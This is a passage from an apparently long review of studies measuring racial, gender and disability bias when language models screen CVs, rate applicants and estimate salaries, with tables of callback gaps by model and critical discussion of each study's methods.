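| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12, favouring White | yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 0.35, favouring Black | no |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 0.61, favouring Black | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 3.01, favouring Black | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | 0.16, favouring Black | no |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | 0.37, favouring Black | no |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 0.16, favouring Black | no |
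| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 1.04, favouring Black | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 0.70, favouring Black | yes |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | 0.40, favouring Black | no |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 1.04, favouring Black | yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 0.14, favouring Black | no |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | 0.67, favouring Black | yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 1.60, favouring Black | yes |

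GPT-3.5's callback gap between White-sounding and Black-sounding names is 2.1 percentage points, the same as Kline and colleagues measured among large US employers. The relative gap is much smaller because GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every applicant. A White-sounding name brought only about 2% more callbacks, compared with 9% among the human employers. The gap is easier to see in GPT-3.5's rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for applicants with Black-sounding names and 8% for those with White-sounding names.

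Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between model generations. In the later models, all 13 estimates favour Black-sounding names, and seven remain significant after the strictest correction.

The evidence for the starting point is much weaker, because GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model tested and may not have been typical. Vohra and Ravikiran cite work by Tamkin and colleagues that found favouritism toward women and minorities as early as 2023, so at least one model from that time already had the opposite bias.

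Gao and colleagues also report a single racial gap for men and women combined. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men in most of their models, four of which date from 2024, but it almost disappeared in the average for all Black applicants. The later models in the table could therefore favour Black-sounding names on average and still mark down Black men.

Gao and colleagues also argue that models first overcorrected and then became neutral as developers improved their methods. They point to OpenAI's models, where GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. But the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 in favour of White names, so a gap close to GPT-4o-mini's 0.61 remains possible. Other companies' models show no such return to neutrality. Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1, both from 2026, favour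 Black-sounding names by more than a point.

Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the text such a model normally writes before it answers, so a recruiter who leaves it on may get different decisions. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their own test with reasoning on, for two models in one domain, the slight advantage they had measured for Black-sounding names shrank.

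The table's result for GPT-oss-120b deserves little weight. The share of applicants who received a yes was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although Gao and colleagues used the same prompt and built both tests from the same bank of profiles. They do not explain the difference, which is ten times as large as any racial gap they found.

### Other tests of models from 2024 and 2025

Several other researchers found gaps in the same direction as those Gao and colleagues found in the later models. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found moderate disparities by race and gender using applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit in which the models rated women and people of colour above White men based on CVs and interview transcripts. In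 mid-2025, Webster found that a slower version of ChatGPT scored an underqualified applicant above the nameless control when the name sounded Black, but not when it sounded White or Hispanic.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the largest gaps, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, which showed little bias when given a simple prompt. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, racial and gender gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even though every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction. Whenever a racial gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants.

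The prompt Gao and colleagues used for the table above did not describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. A model with a gap of half a point under their prompt could have a much larger gap under an employer's prompt that does.

### Names and the wording of summaries

An applicant's name can affect how a model describes them even when a recruiter asks for a summary instead of a score. *Bias in the Tails* covers nearly a million summaries by GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each CV and job posting, a model wrote eight summaries, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The prompt asked for three factual sentences and a fourth on how the applicant's experience suited the job.

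The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but in a small share of cases it changed a lot. For one chief executive job, the Llama model wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same CV carried a Black man's name, it listed "staff management" and "fiscal accountability", which sounds more like experience than potential. The researchers used a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each sentence presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. It gave 0.08 to the sentence about the Asian woman and 0.90 to the one about the Black man. A human reader might see a much smaller difference, so some of the gap may come from the classifier.

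The researchers then tested whether the wording could affect a decision. They had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, using the CV, the fourth sentence alone or the whole summary, and set a cutoff of 6. If *k* of the eight versions reach the cutoff, the share of pairs in which one version passes and the other fails is:

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

If one version passes and seven fail, for example, the share is 7/28, or 25%. The average of this share over all CVs is the flip rate, the chance that swapping one of the eight names for another changes the decision. For summaries that Gemma had written, the rates were:

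| Model giving the rating | CV | Fourth sentence only | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the models rated the CVs directly. The differences between groups became negligible when the models saw only the fourth sentence, but decisions about individual applicants changed more often. A comparison of callback rates would not reveal these changes because they favour no group in particular, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of how a sentence happened to be worded.

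Much of this instability has little to do with race. The researchers also ran every request twice with the same name. Among the cases where a different name produced an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, 72% to 88% also changed that much when the name stayed the same. So changing the name mostly affects summaries that were already unstable, and eight summaries for a single name would also have produced some flips. Employers could find about three quarters of the fragile cases by requesting each summary twice, without needing to know the applicant's race.

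### The newest models

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in the five most recent models covered by these studies, which include GPT-5.6 Terra. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for White-sounding names, a difference that chance could explain. On a five-point rating scale, applicants with Black-sounding names averaged 0.047 points more than those with White-sounding names, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.084 points.

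These figures are averages over five models, so they can hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five, and measured a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black-sounding names. If only one of the five models had a gap of that size, the average would move by about 0.2 points, and Vohra and Ravikiran's data cannot rule out a shift that small. They also used only 12 base applications for hiring, while Gao and colleagues used 6,006 vacancies.

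OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, but no preprint with a name test of them seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The safety reports that developers publish with new models, known as system cards, may contain such tests.

### Why the studies disagree on direction

Changes in the models cannot be the whole explanation, because studies of a single model also conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV studies of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which Lippens used. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find bias by pregnancy and political affiliation. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men.

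Studies disagree partly because they set models different tasks. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups when choosing between applicants but penalised the same groups when setting salaries one at a time. Keita and colleagues also asked models for salaries, and combined names with other cues such as affiliations and languages. For GPT-3.5, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups of the same gender showed significant differences, and for a Llama model none did. CVs with Asian cues received the highest estimates on average, and those with White or Native American cues the lowest. Models also failed most often to identify those last two groups, so the order may partly reflect how clearly a CV suggested any minority background.

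How strict the model is may also matter. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants in Gao and colleagues' test, so a name could change the outcome only for the weakest applicants. In An and colleagues' example with a cutoff of 80, about 35% passed, so the name mattered for much stronger applicants. Both results can be correct if a model treats names differently at the two ends of the scale.

The wording of a job advertisement can also change the racial gap in scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job title. One version stressed equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Six small open models rated how well each job suited a candidate, and the second version strongly lowered the scores of non-White candidates.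 The profiles stated each candidate's race, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that this label was the main cause of the effect, so names might produce a weaker one. Because the models rated whether the job suited the candidate, a low score could reflect a prediction that the candidate would feel unwelcome there.

In An and colleagues' data, the penalty for Black men seemed smaller on CVs with addresses in California and New York than on those with addresses in Florida, Georgia and Texas. They call this only suggestive, since five states are too few to separate the effect of politics from other differences between them.

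Keita and colleagues report that when Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) had models write emails telling applicants whether they had the job, acceptance rates clearly changed with the wording of the prompt, which had 820 versions. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect of wording in their 2026 models, but they tried only two alternatives.

Most of the measured gaps are so small that changing the prompt, job or cutoff could reverse them. An employer who reads that a model favours one group by half a point therefore cannot assume that it will favour the same group when any of these changes.

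## Gender signalled by names, pronouns and wording

When researchers ask models whom to interview, most models released since 2024 slightly favour women. When asked for a salary estimate, models tend to suggest higher figures for men, though part of that gap comes from the wording of the CV and not from the applicant's gender. Results also differ between occupations, because models lean towards the gender that usually does the job.

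### Callbacks

Gao and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no test on 13 of their 14 models, this time comparing men and women. Each pair was a man and a woman with names from the same racial group and otherwise identical profiles. Every model judged 48,048 pairs, twice as many as in the race test.

| Model | Said yes | Callback gap in points | Significant after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
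| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1.92, favouring men | yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5.80, favouring women | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1.85, favouring women | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 0.84, favouring women | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 0.53, favouring women | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | 0.03, favouring women | no |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 0.68, favouring women | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 2.12, favouring women | yes |
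| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.41, favouring women | yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 0.63, favouring women | yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 0.11, favouring men | no |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.18, favouring women | no |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 0.67, favouring women | yes |

Only Claude 3 Haiku's gap is large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The model accepted about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 5.80 points means it accepted roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The ratio of men's to women's acceptance rates is about 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8. For every other model the ratio is above 0.95.

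The four models from 2026 all have gaps below 0.7 points. The evidence that OpenAI's models have returned to neutrality is stronger for gender than for race. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.14 points in favour of women to 0.35 in favour of men, which excludes any gap close to GPT-4o-mini's 1.85.

Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black-sounding names tend to favour women, and they take this as a sign that post-training shifted both preferences together. The pattern depends on GPT-3.5, since the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models but −0.07 without it. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap but no significant racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap among the later models but a gender gap of less than a point.

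An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women slightly higher than men, so its preference for men does not carry over to scoring. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found a bias against men when models scored CVs.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

When Rozado had 22 models choose between two CVs, they chose women 56.9% of the time. This preference was statistically significant in every model and in all of the 70 occupations except carpentry. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were no less biased than the others. The order of the CVs affected the choice about twice as much as gender did.

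The women's share of selections rose to 58.9% when Rozado added a line stating each applicant's gender. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternated which label stood for the woman, the share returned to half, so the preference came from the names and not from an imbalance in the CVs. He also put pronouns after the name of one applicant in each pair. The models chose that applicant 53.0% of the time, and both "he/him" and "she/her" gave an advantage. Models may therefore favour applicants who list any pronouns, which would help whichever gender lists them more often.

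Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked six small open models which of two equally qualified applicants, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. There were no CVs, so a model that agreed to choose had only the advertisement and the two titles. They later repeated the test with the titles in reverse order. The table shows how often each model chose the woman, with the average of the two orders in the last column.

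| Model | "Mr." first | "Ms." first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

These figures do not support the abstract's claim that most of the models tend to favour men. When "Mr." came first, three models favoured men and three favoured women. Averaged over both orders, only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 favoured men. Ministral chose whichever title came first, which is why it looks like the most biased model in the first column.

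The choice also changed easily with the prompt. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama-3.1 to answer as a person highly open to new experiences, it chose the woman 95% of the time. When told to answer as a disagreeable person, it refused to choose in 64% of cases, often on the ground that the choice would be discriminatory, and chose the woman in only 11% of the rest. About 2% of the advertisements asked for a man or a woman. Llama-3.1 chose a man for 87% of those requesting a man and a woman for 90% of those requesting a woman.

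The abstract also links the preference for men to better-paid jobs. The evidence for this is stronger, though not uniform. Just over a third of the advertisements stated a salary. In their answers, three models recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men, two recommended them for higher-paid jobs, and Qwen2.5 showed no difference. But a model that nearly always picks the man is hard to compare with one that nearly always picks the woman. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore set a separate cutoff for each model, based on the probability it assigned to answering "Ms.", so that women got exactly half of the recommendations.

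After this adjustment, five of the six models recommended women for worse-paid jobs, with gaps ranging from about 9% for Llama-3.1 and Granite to about 57% for Ministral. Llama-3 recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Ministral's figure is unreliable, because women got the better-paid jobs in its actual answers, and its probabilities came from the prompt in which it almost always chose "Mr." The result for Llama-3.1 is more informative. Its pay gap vanished once Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared jobs in the same occupation and state with similar requirements and hours, so the model was steering women towards lower-paid kinds of work rather than the worst-paid vacancies within each kind.

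### Salary estimates

Keita and colleagues asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one each from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) what an applicant should earn. They took 2,484 CVs from a public dataset and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had each model assess every version both as an ordinary recruiter who works under time pressure and has had no training in avoiding bias, and as a senior expert who uses standard pay frameworks and has had training in fairness.

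The man's version had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. When the recruiter was described as a trained expert, the gap was smaller for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek but larger for Llama and Mistral.

Keita and colleagues also asked for a salary "based on the name only", although the model still received the whole CV. This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. For Mistral acting as an ordinary recruiter, it rose from $2,088 to $4,846. Few employers would write such a prompt, but the result shows that the models associated names with pay and that the rest of the CV partly offset this.

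### Separating the name from the wording

To separate the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the gendered wording, Keita and colleagues used the crossed versions of 300 CVs described earlier. Besides adjectives, the wording included leadership phrases, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Let *S*(*n*, *w*) be the average salary estimate for a CV with name *n* and wording *w*, each of which can be male (m) or female (f). The effect of the name, including the title and pronouns, is its average effect under the two wordings:

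name effect = ½[*S*(m, m) − *S*(f, m)] + ½[*S*(m, f) − *S*(f, f)]

The effect of the wording is its average effect under the two names:

wording effect = ½[*S*(m, m) − *S*(m, f)] + ½[*S*(f, m) − *S*(f, f)]

Adding the two lines cancels the crossed versions and leaves *S*(m, m) − *S*(f, f), the original gap between the man's and the woman's version. The results cover four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then. The numbers are percentages of the average estimate for the women's versions, and positive numbers mean a higher estimate for the male name or wording.

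| Model | Role | Name effect | Wording effect | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | ordinary | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | ordinary | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | ordinary | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | senior | −0.19 (not significant) | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek | senior | 0.45 (not significant) | 1.51 | 1.96 |
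| Llama | senior | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | senior | 0.47 (not significant) | 2.85 | 3.32 |

The wording had a significant effect in all eight cases, and the name in four. In those four, the name explained 32% (Mistral) to 59% (DeepSeek) of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. With only 300 CVs, these shares are approximate.

Only the name effect measures unequal treatment of men and women. A man whose CV described him as an empathetic people manager also got a lower pay estimate, and an employer may have good reason to pay a technical lead more. The range of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore overstates how much the models lowered estimates because applicants were women. But if women's real CVs contain more of the wording that lowers estimates, women will still get lower estimates on average, which is closer to disparate impact. The size of that effect is unknown because Keita and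 colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped phrases, mostly from lists generated by a language model.

GPT-4o-mini favoured women in callbacks by 1.85 points but gave them lower salary estimates. Separating the effects of names and wording resolves this apparent contradiction. The crossed versions show no sign that the model gave women lower estimates because of their names, so its salary gap came from the wording. The DeepSeek results still conflict. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women in callbacks by 2.12 points, while the DeepSeek model in the salary test, possibly a different version, gave men 1.47% higher estimates for the name alone when it played the ordinary recruiter.

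A title can signal marital status as well as gender, since "Mrs." implies that a woman is married. For GPT-3.5, the salary gap differed by $570 between women called "Mrs." and women called "Ms." The other models showed no significant difference.

Keita and colleagues also had the models write a short recommendation for each crossed version of the CV. The name made almost no difference to how warm or assertive the adjectives were, with only one of the 16 effects tested being significant. The CV's wording mattered much more, partly because the models repeated its adjectives. A recruiter who reads that one applicant is "supportive" and another "strategic" may therefore be reading the applicants' own choice of words.

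### CVs that a model has written

Applicants also use language models to write their CVs, so the wording may come from the model. A team at Bocconi University in Milan studied both the writing and the evaluation of CVs in *Automating inequality?* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team had registered the project in 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. It had six models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, 60 per model for each occupation, and assigned the applicant's gender at random. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

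The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The team then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to guess which gender each text had been written for. It was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common genders, so deleting the name from such a CV does not make it anonymous. However, the classifier was trained specifically for this task, so its success does not prove that a model screening the CV would pick up the same signal.

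When the prompt gave the models more detail about the applicant's education and experience, the CVs they wrote for men and women became more alike, but their scoring remained biased. Changing only the stated gender on a finished CV could still change its score, so both the wording of a CV and the gender stated on it could lower a woman's score.

When the applicant's gender was stated, the models also suggested salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations where women earn much less than men. When a name replaced the stated gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

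### Opposite gaps that cancel out

The Bocconi team found almost no gender gap in screening scores averaged over all 98 occupations. However, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where more than 80% are women.

The average hides this because it adds up gaps of opposite sign. If *g* is the gap in an occupation and *w* is that occupation's share of the CVs, then:

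average gap = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*₉₈*g*₉₈

Suppose that women score 2.7% lower than men in ten of the 98 occupations, 2.7% higher in another ten, and the same in the remaining 78. With equal numbers of CVs per occupation, the average gap is zero, but a woman applying for a job in one of the first ten, such as electrician, still scores 2.7% lower. The average also depends on which occupations the researchers choose. If women scored higher in 20 of the 98 and lower in only ten, the same model would appear to favour women by about 0.3%.

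A 2.7% gap in scores can change who passes a first screening round. In a simulation of such a round, women applying for jobs in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that earlier studies contradicted one another because opposite gender gaps cancelled out. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because the models in Rozado's test preferred women in all 70 occupations and so had no opposite gaps to cancel. Their preference was still stronger in occupations with more women (correlation 0.48).

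Both results are consistent with a general tilt towards one gender combined with a preference for women that rises with their share of the occupation. In the Bocconi study the general tilt was close to zero, so the preference went to men in male-dominated occupations and to women in female-dominated ones. In Rozado's test the tilt towards women was strong enough to outweigh the stereotype even for carpenters. In the Indian advertisements, Llama-3.1 tilted towards men. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs, so it favoured men or was neutral almost everywhere but still followed the same stereotype.

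Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs in six occupations, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when changed to present the applicant as a man, and men's CVs for nursing or primary school teaching jobs scored higher when changed to present the applicant as a woman.

In Kline and colleagues' experiment on human employers, some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these gaps also cancelled out across companies. Gao and colleagues report a single gender gap per model for a mixture of entry-level jobs, so their callback results could hide opposite gaps between jobs.

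Carrasco Farré concludes that audits should test one occupation at a time. This takes far more data than measuring a single average across occupations, because each occupation needs enough CVs to distinguish a gap of two or three percent from chance. This is easier for an employer that hires for only a few kinds of job, since it can use all its test CVs on those.

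## Disability disclosed in a CV

Researchers have tested language models for disability bias much less often than for racial or gender bias. In a table of nine earlier hiring audits, Keita and colleagues list only one that concerns disability. In most of the available tests, disclosing a disability lowers an applicant's chances, but the estimated penalty ranges from slight to severe. One reason is that some researchers add awards from disability organisations to a CV, while others state outright whether the applicant has a disability.

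### GPT-4 and disability-related awards

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of one CV. Kate Glazko, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had seen recruiters say online that they used ChatGPT to summarise CVs and rank candidates (University of Washington, 2024).

The CV belonged to one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The job was a student research position at a large US software company, and the student had already passed a recruiter's initial screen for it. One version of the CV had 49 items, and the other added four that mentioned a disability: being a finalist for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, an appearance on a student panel and membership of a national student association. In five conditions these items named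 a particular disability, and in the sixth they used only the word "disability".

The longer CV contained everything in the shorter one plus four achievements, so an unbiased evaluator should have ranked it first. Glazko and colleagues ran each comparison ten times in ChatGPT's web interface.

| Disability mentioned | Longer CV ranked first, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Autism | 0 |
| Deafness | 1 |
| Depression | 2 |
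| Cerebral palsy | 2 |
| Blindness | 5 |
| "Disability" only | 5 |

GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first in 15 of 60 trials and the shorter CV first in the other 45, with no ties. If each ranking were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 7,000 experiments.

As a baseline, Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two copies of the shorter CV. It declared a tie in seven of ten trials. In the other three it ranked one copy higher, once while acknowledging that the two were identical. The researchers counted these three rankings as errors, along with every trial in which the longer CV lost. GPT-4's error rate was significantly higher than the baseline for autism, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy.

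The baseline makes the test somewhat too easy to pass. GPT-4 could avoid an error with identical CVs by declaring a tie, but it never declared one with different CVs. A model that chose at random between two different CVs would make about five errors in ten, not three. Compared with random choice, the results for autism and deafness still stand out, but a split at least as uneven as two to eight, the result for depression and cerebral palsy, would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

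GPT-4 might also have marked the CV down for containing extra awards of little relevance, whatever their subject. To check this, the researchers changed or removed the label on the four added items. GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first in all ten trials when the items had no label, in six of ten when they referred to athletics and in seven of ten when they referred to Seattle. Some of the remaining trials were ties. So the extra items alone did not count against the applicant. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 since the main experiment, so the comparison is not exact, but the researchers had obtained similar results in earlier trials.

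The same check shows that the experiment provides little evidence about bias in the blindness and "disability" conditions. Each had five wins in ten, barely below the six for athletics.

### How GPT-4 explained its rankings

After each ranking, the researchers asked GPT-4 to list each candidate's pros and cons. It often treated the disability items as diversity work. The abbreviation DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) appeared 290 times in its comments on the longer CVs and 113 times in its comments on the shorter one. The longer CVs had three items under that heading, and the shorter one had two.

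GPT-4 also described the applicant's research as narrow. In the cerebral palsy condition, it wrote that the research was "primarily centered around specific areas like AI for cerebral palsy", although none of the added items was a research project. In the autism condition, it wrote that the CV had "less emphasis on leadership roles", although that CV listed an additional leadership award. The word "research" appeared 664 times in comments on the shorter CV and 493 times in comments on the longer CVs, which listed the same research. GPT-4 used "commendable" 30 times, always about a longer CV and usually next to a criticism.

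Glazko and colleagues read these comments as ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The comments are weaker evidence of why GPT-4 ranked the CVs as it did. It wrote the pros and cons after ranking the CVs, so they cannot have influenced the ranking and may be only a justification for it.

The comments also do not show whether GPT-4 marked down disability or advocacy of any kind in an applicant for a technical job. The check with other awards cannot separate the two, because athletics and Seattle do not suggest advocacy. Awards for environmental campaigning, for instance, could have. The differences between disabilities favour disability as the explanation, since the same four items did worse when they mentioned autism than when they mentioned blindness. But with ten trials per condition, chance would produce differences this large roughly 4% of the time.

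### One CV and one job

All 60 trials concern one applicant and one job. Repeating a request ten times shows how consistently GPT-4 preferred the shorter CV, but not how it would treat other applicants. The same four items might have been an advantage for a job in social work or education. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge the small scale and attribute it to their use of the web interface, since the API did not yet allow them to upload documents for comparison.

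The researchers do not report whether they alternated the order of the two CVs. Most of the models in Rozado's experiment favoured the CV they saw first, while in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) four newer models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. If the shorter CV was always in the favoured position, that could explain some of its 45 wins. But if the researchers used the same order when the awards had nothing to do with disability, position could not easily explain all 45, because the longer CV usually won those comparisons.

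The control CV left out the disability items, so the two CVs differed in achievements as well as in disclosure of disability. The researchers chose this design because disabled applicants do omit such items, and some of the researchers had received advice to do so themselves. They decided against keeping the award and deleting the word "disability" from its name, because an applicant who did that might be falsifying the CV. The experiment therefore tests whether this applicant would have done better to leave the items out, but it does not isolate the effect of disability. If GPT-4 gave the applicant any credit for the achievements, the penalty for disability was larger than the rankings suggest.

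GPT-4's preference was not fixed, since a customised version with written instructions against ableism ranked the longer CV first in 37 of 60 trials.

### Answers to a disability question

Many employers ask applicants about disability on a form separate from the CV. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how including the answer affects a model's choice of applicant. They gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini, three profiles with the same name, gender and race. One applicant reported a current or past disability, another reported none, and the third declined to answer. They told each model that all three had similar qualifications and instructed it to pick one. They shuffled the order of the profiles and used 16 occupations in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates.

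All five models picked the applicant without a disability most often in every occupation. Assuming that each model made about 102,000 choices, the overall test statistic implies that the models picked this applicant 70% to 74% of the time. If the answer about disability had made no difference, the figure would have been 33%.

Llama 3.2 and Mistral picked applicants who declined to say whether they had a disability more often than those who reported one, but less often than those who reported none. GPT-4o-mini picked applicants who declined to answer least often of the three groups.

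The models' explanations often included the assumption that a disabled employee would need accommodations (adjustments to the job or workplace) or would struggle to adapt. Mistral's stated reason for choosing one applicant was that he had "built a career without needing accommodations", although the profiles contained no information about anyone's career. GPT-4's comments in the earlier experiment never mentioned the cost of employing a disabled person, although human employers often worry about it. A direct answer about disability may prompt such concerns more readily than an award does.

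Kamruzzaman and Kim also had the models choose between two disabled applicants who differed in gender or race. Most models preferred women, and GPT-4o-mini and Mistral favoured Black applicants more strongly than when the profiles did not mention disability. In their explanations, the models often described a woman or a Black applicant as adding diversity, whereas in the main experiment they mostly described disability as a limitation.

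These percentages probably overstate the effect on a real shortlist. The profiles contained no work history, the applicants were identical apart from one answer, and the models could not declare a tie. In Chen and Xiao's test of ethnic cues, disparities disappeared once most models could declare a tie. An employer can avoid this form of bias by withholding answers to the disability question from the model, but that does not help an applicant whose CV reveals a disability in other ways.

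### How models describe disabled candidates

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write conversations between two hiring managers about a disabled candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidate was blind, had cerebral palsy or was autistic, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or Indian caste. A language model then checked 2,820 conversations for eight kinds of harmful content, such as doubting the candidate's competence or valuing them only for improving the company's diversity.

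At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated attributes. Some kinds appeared up to 58 times as often when the candidate had a disability, but from a very low base. Only 60 conversations were about candidates with no stated attributes, so a rate 58 times as high is possible only if at most one of them contained that kind of content.

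Some of the stereotypes were positive. Models described autistic candidates as exceptionally focused, and Gemini generated a description of a developer who "writes bug-free code". But in Glazko and colleagues' experiment, autism had the worst result of any disability, and GPT-4 cited a lack of leadership, so praise for technical ability need not lead to a better ranking.

The study measures how the managers talk about candidates, not whom they hire. It also counts as harmful some remarks that others might consider supportive, such as GPT-4.1's comment that with the right tools disabled candidates "can be just as productive as anyone else". Phutane and colleagues object that such remarks make a candidate's competence depend on technology.

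Studies of advice outside CV screening also find that disclosure changes what models recommend. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation when the user disclosed being autistic. *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* used hospital discharge summaries of 450 patients. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 1,350 suggestions, 48% were for work as a library assistant, even after the researchers told it to vary the type of job. Steering disabled people towards cautious choices or routine work could limit their careers before they apply for anything.

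### A test with 29 models and 177 occupations

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest test of disability bias. It covers 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine pre-trained ones. Its 177 occupations account for nearly half of US employment.

For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from public data on the education, experience and skills the job requires. They made eight versions of each CV, one for every combination of gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and disability (reported or not). A block of text near the top of each CV stated all three. Each model then chose between two CVs, shown in random order, 400 times per occupation, or 70,800 times in total.

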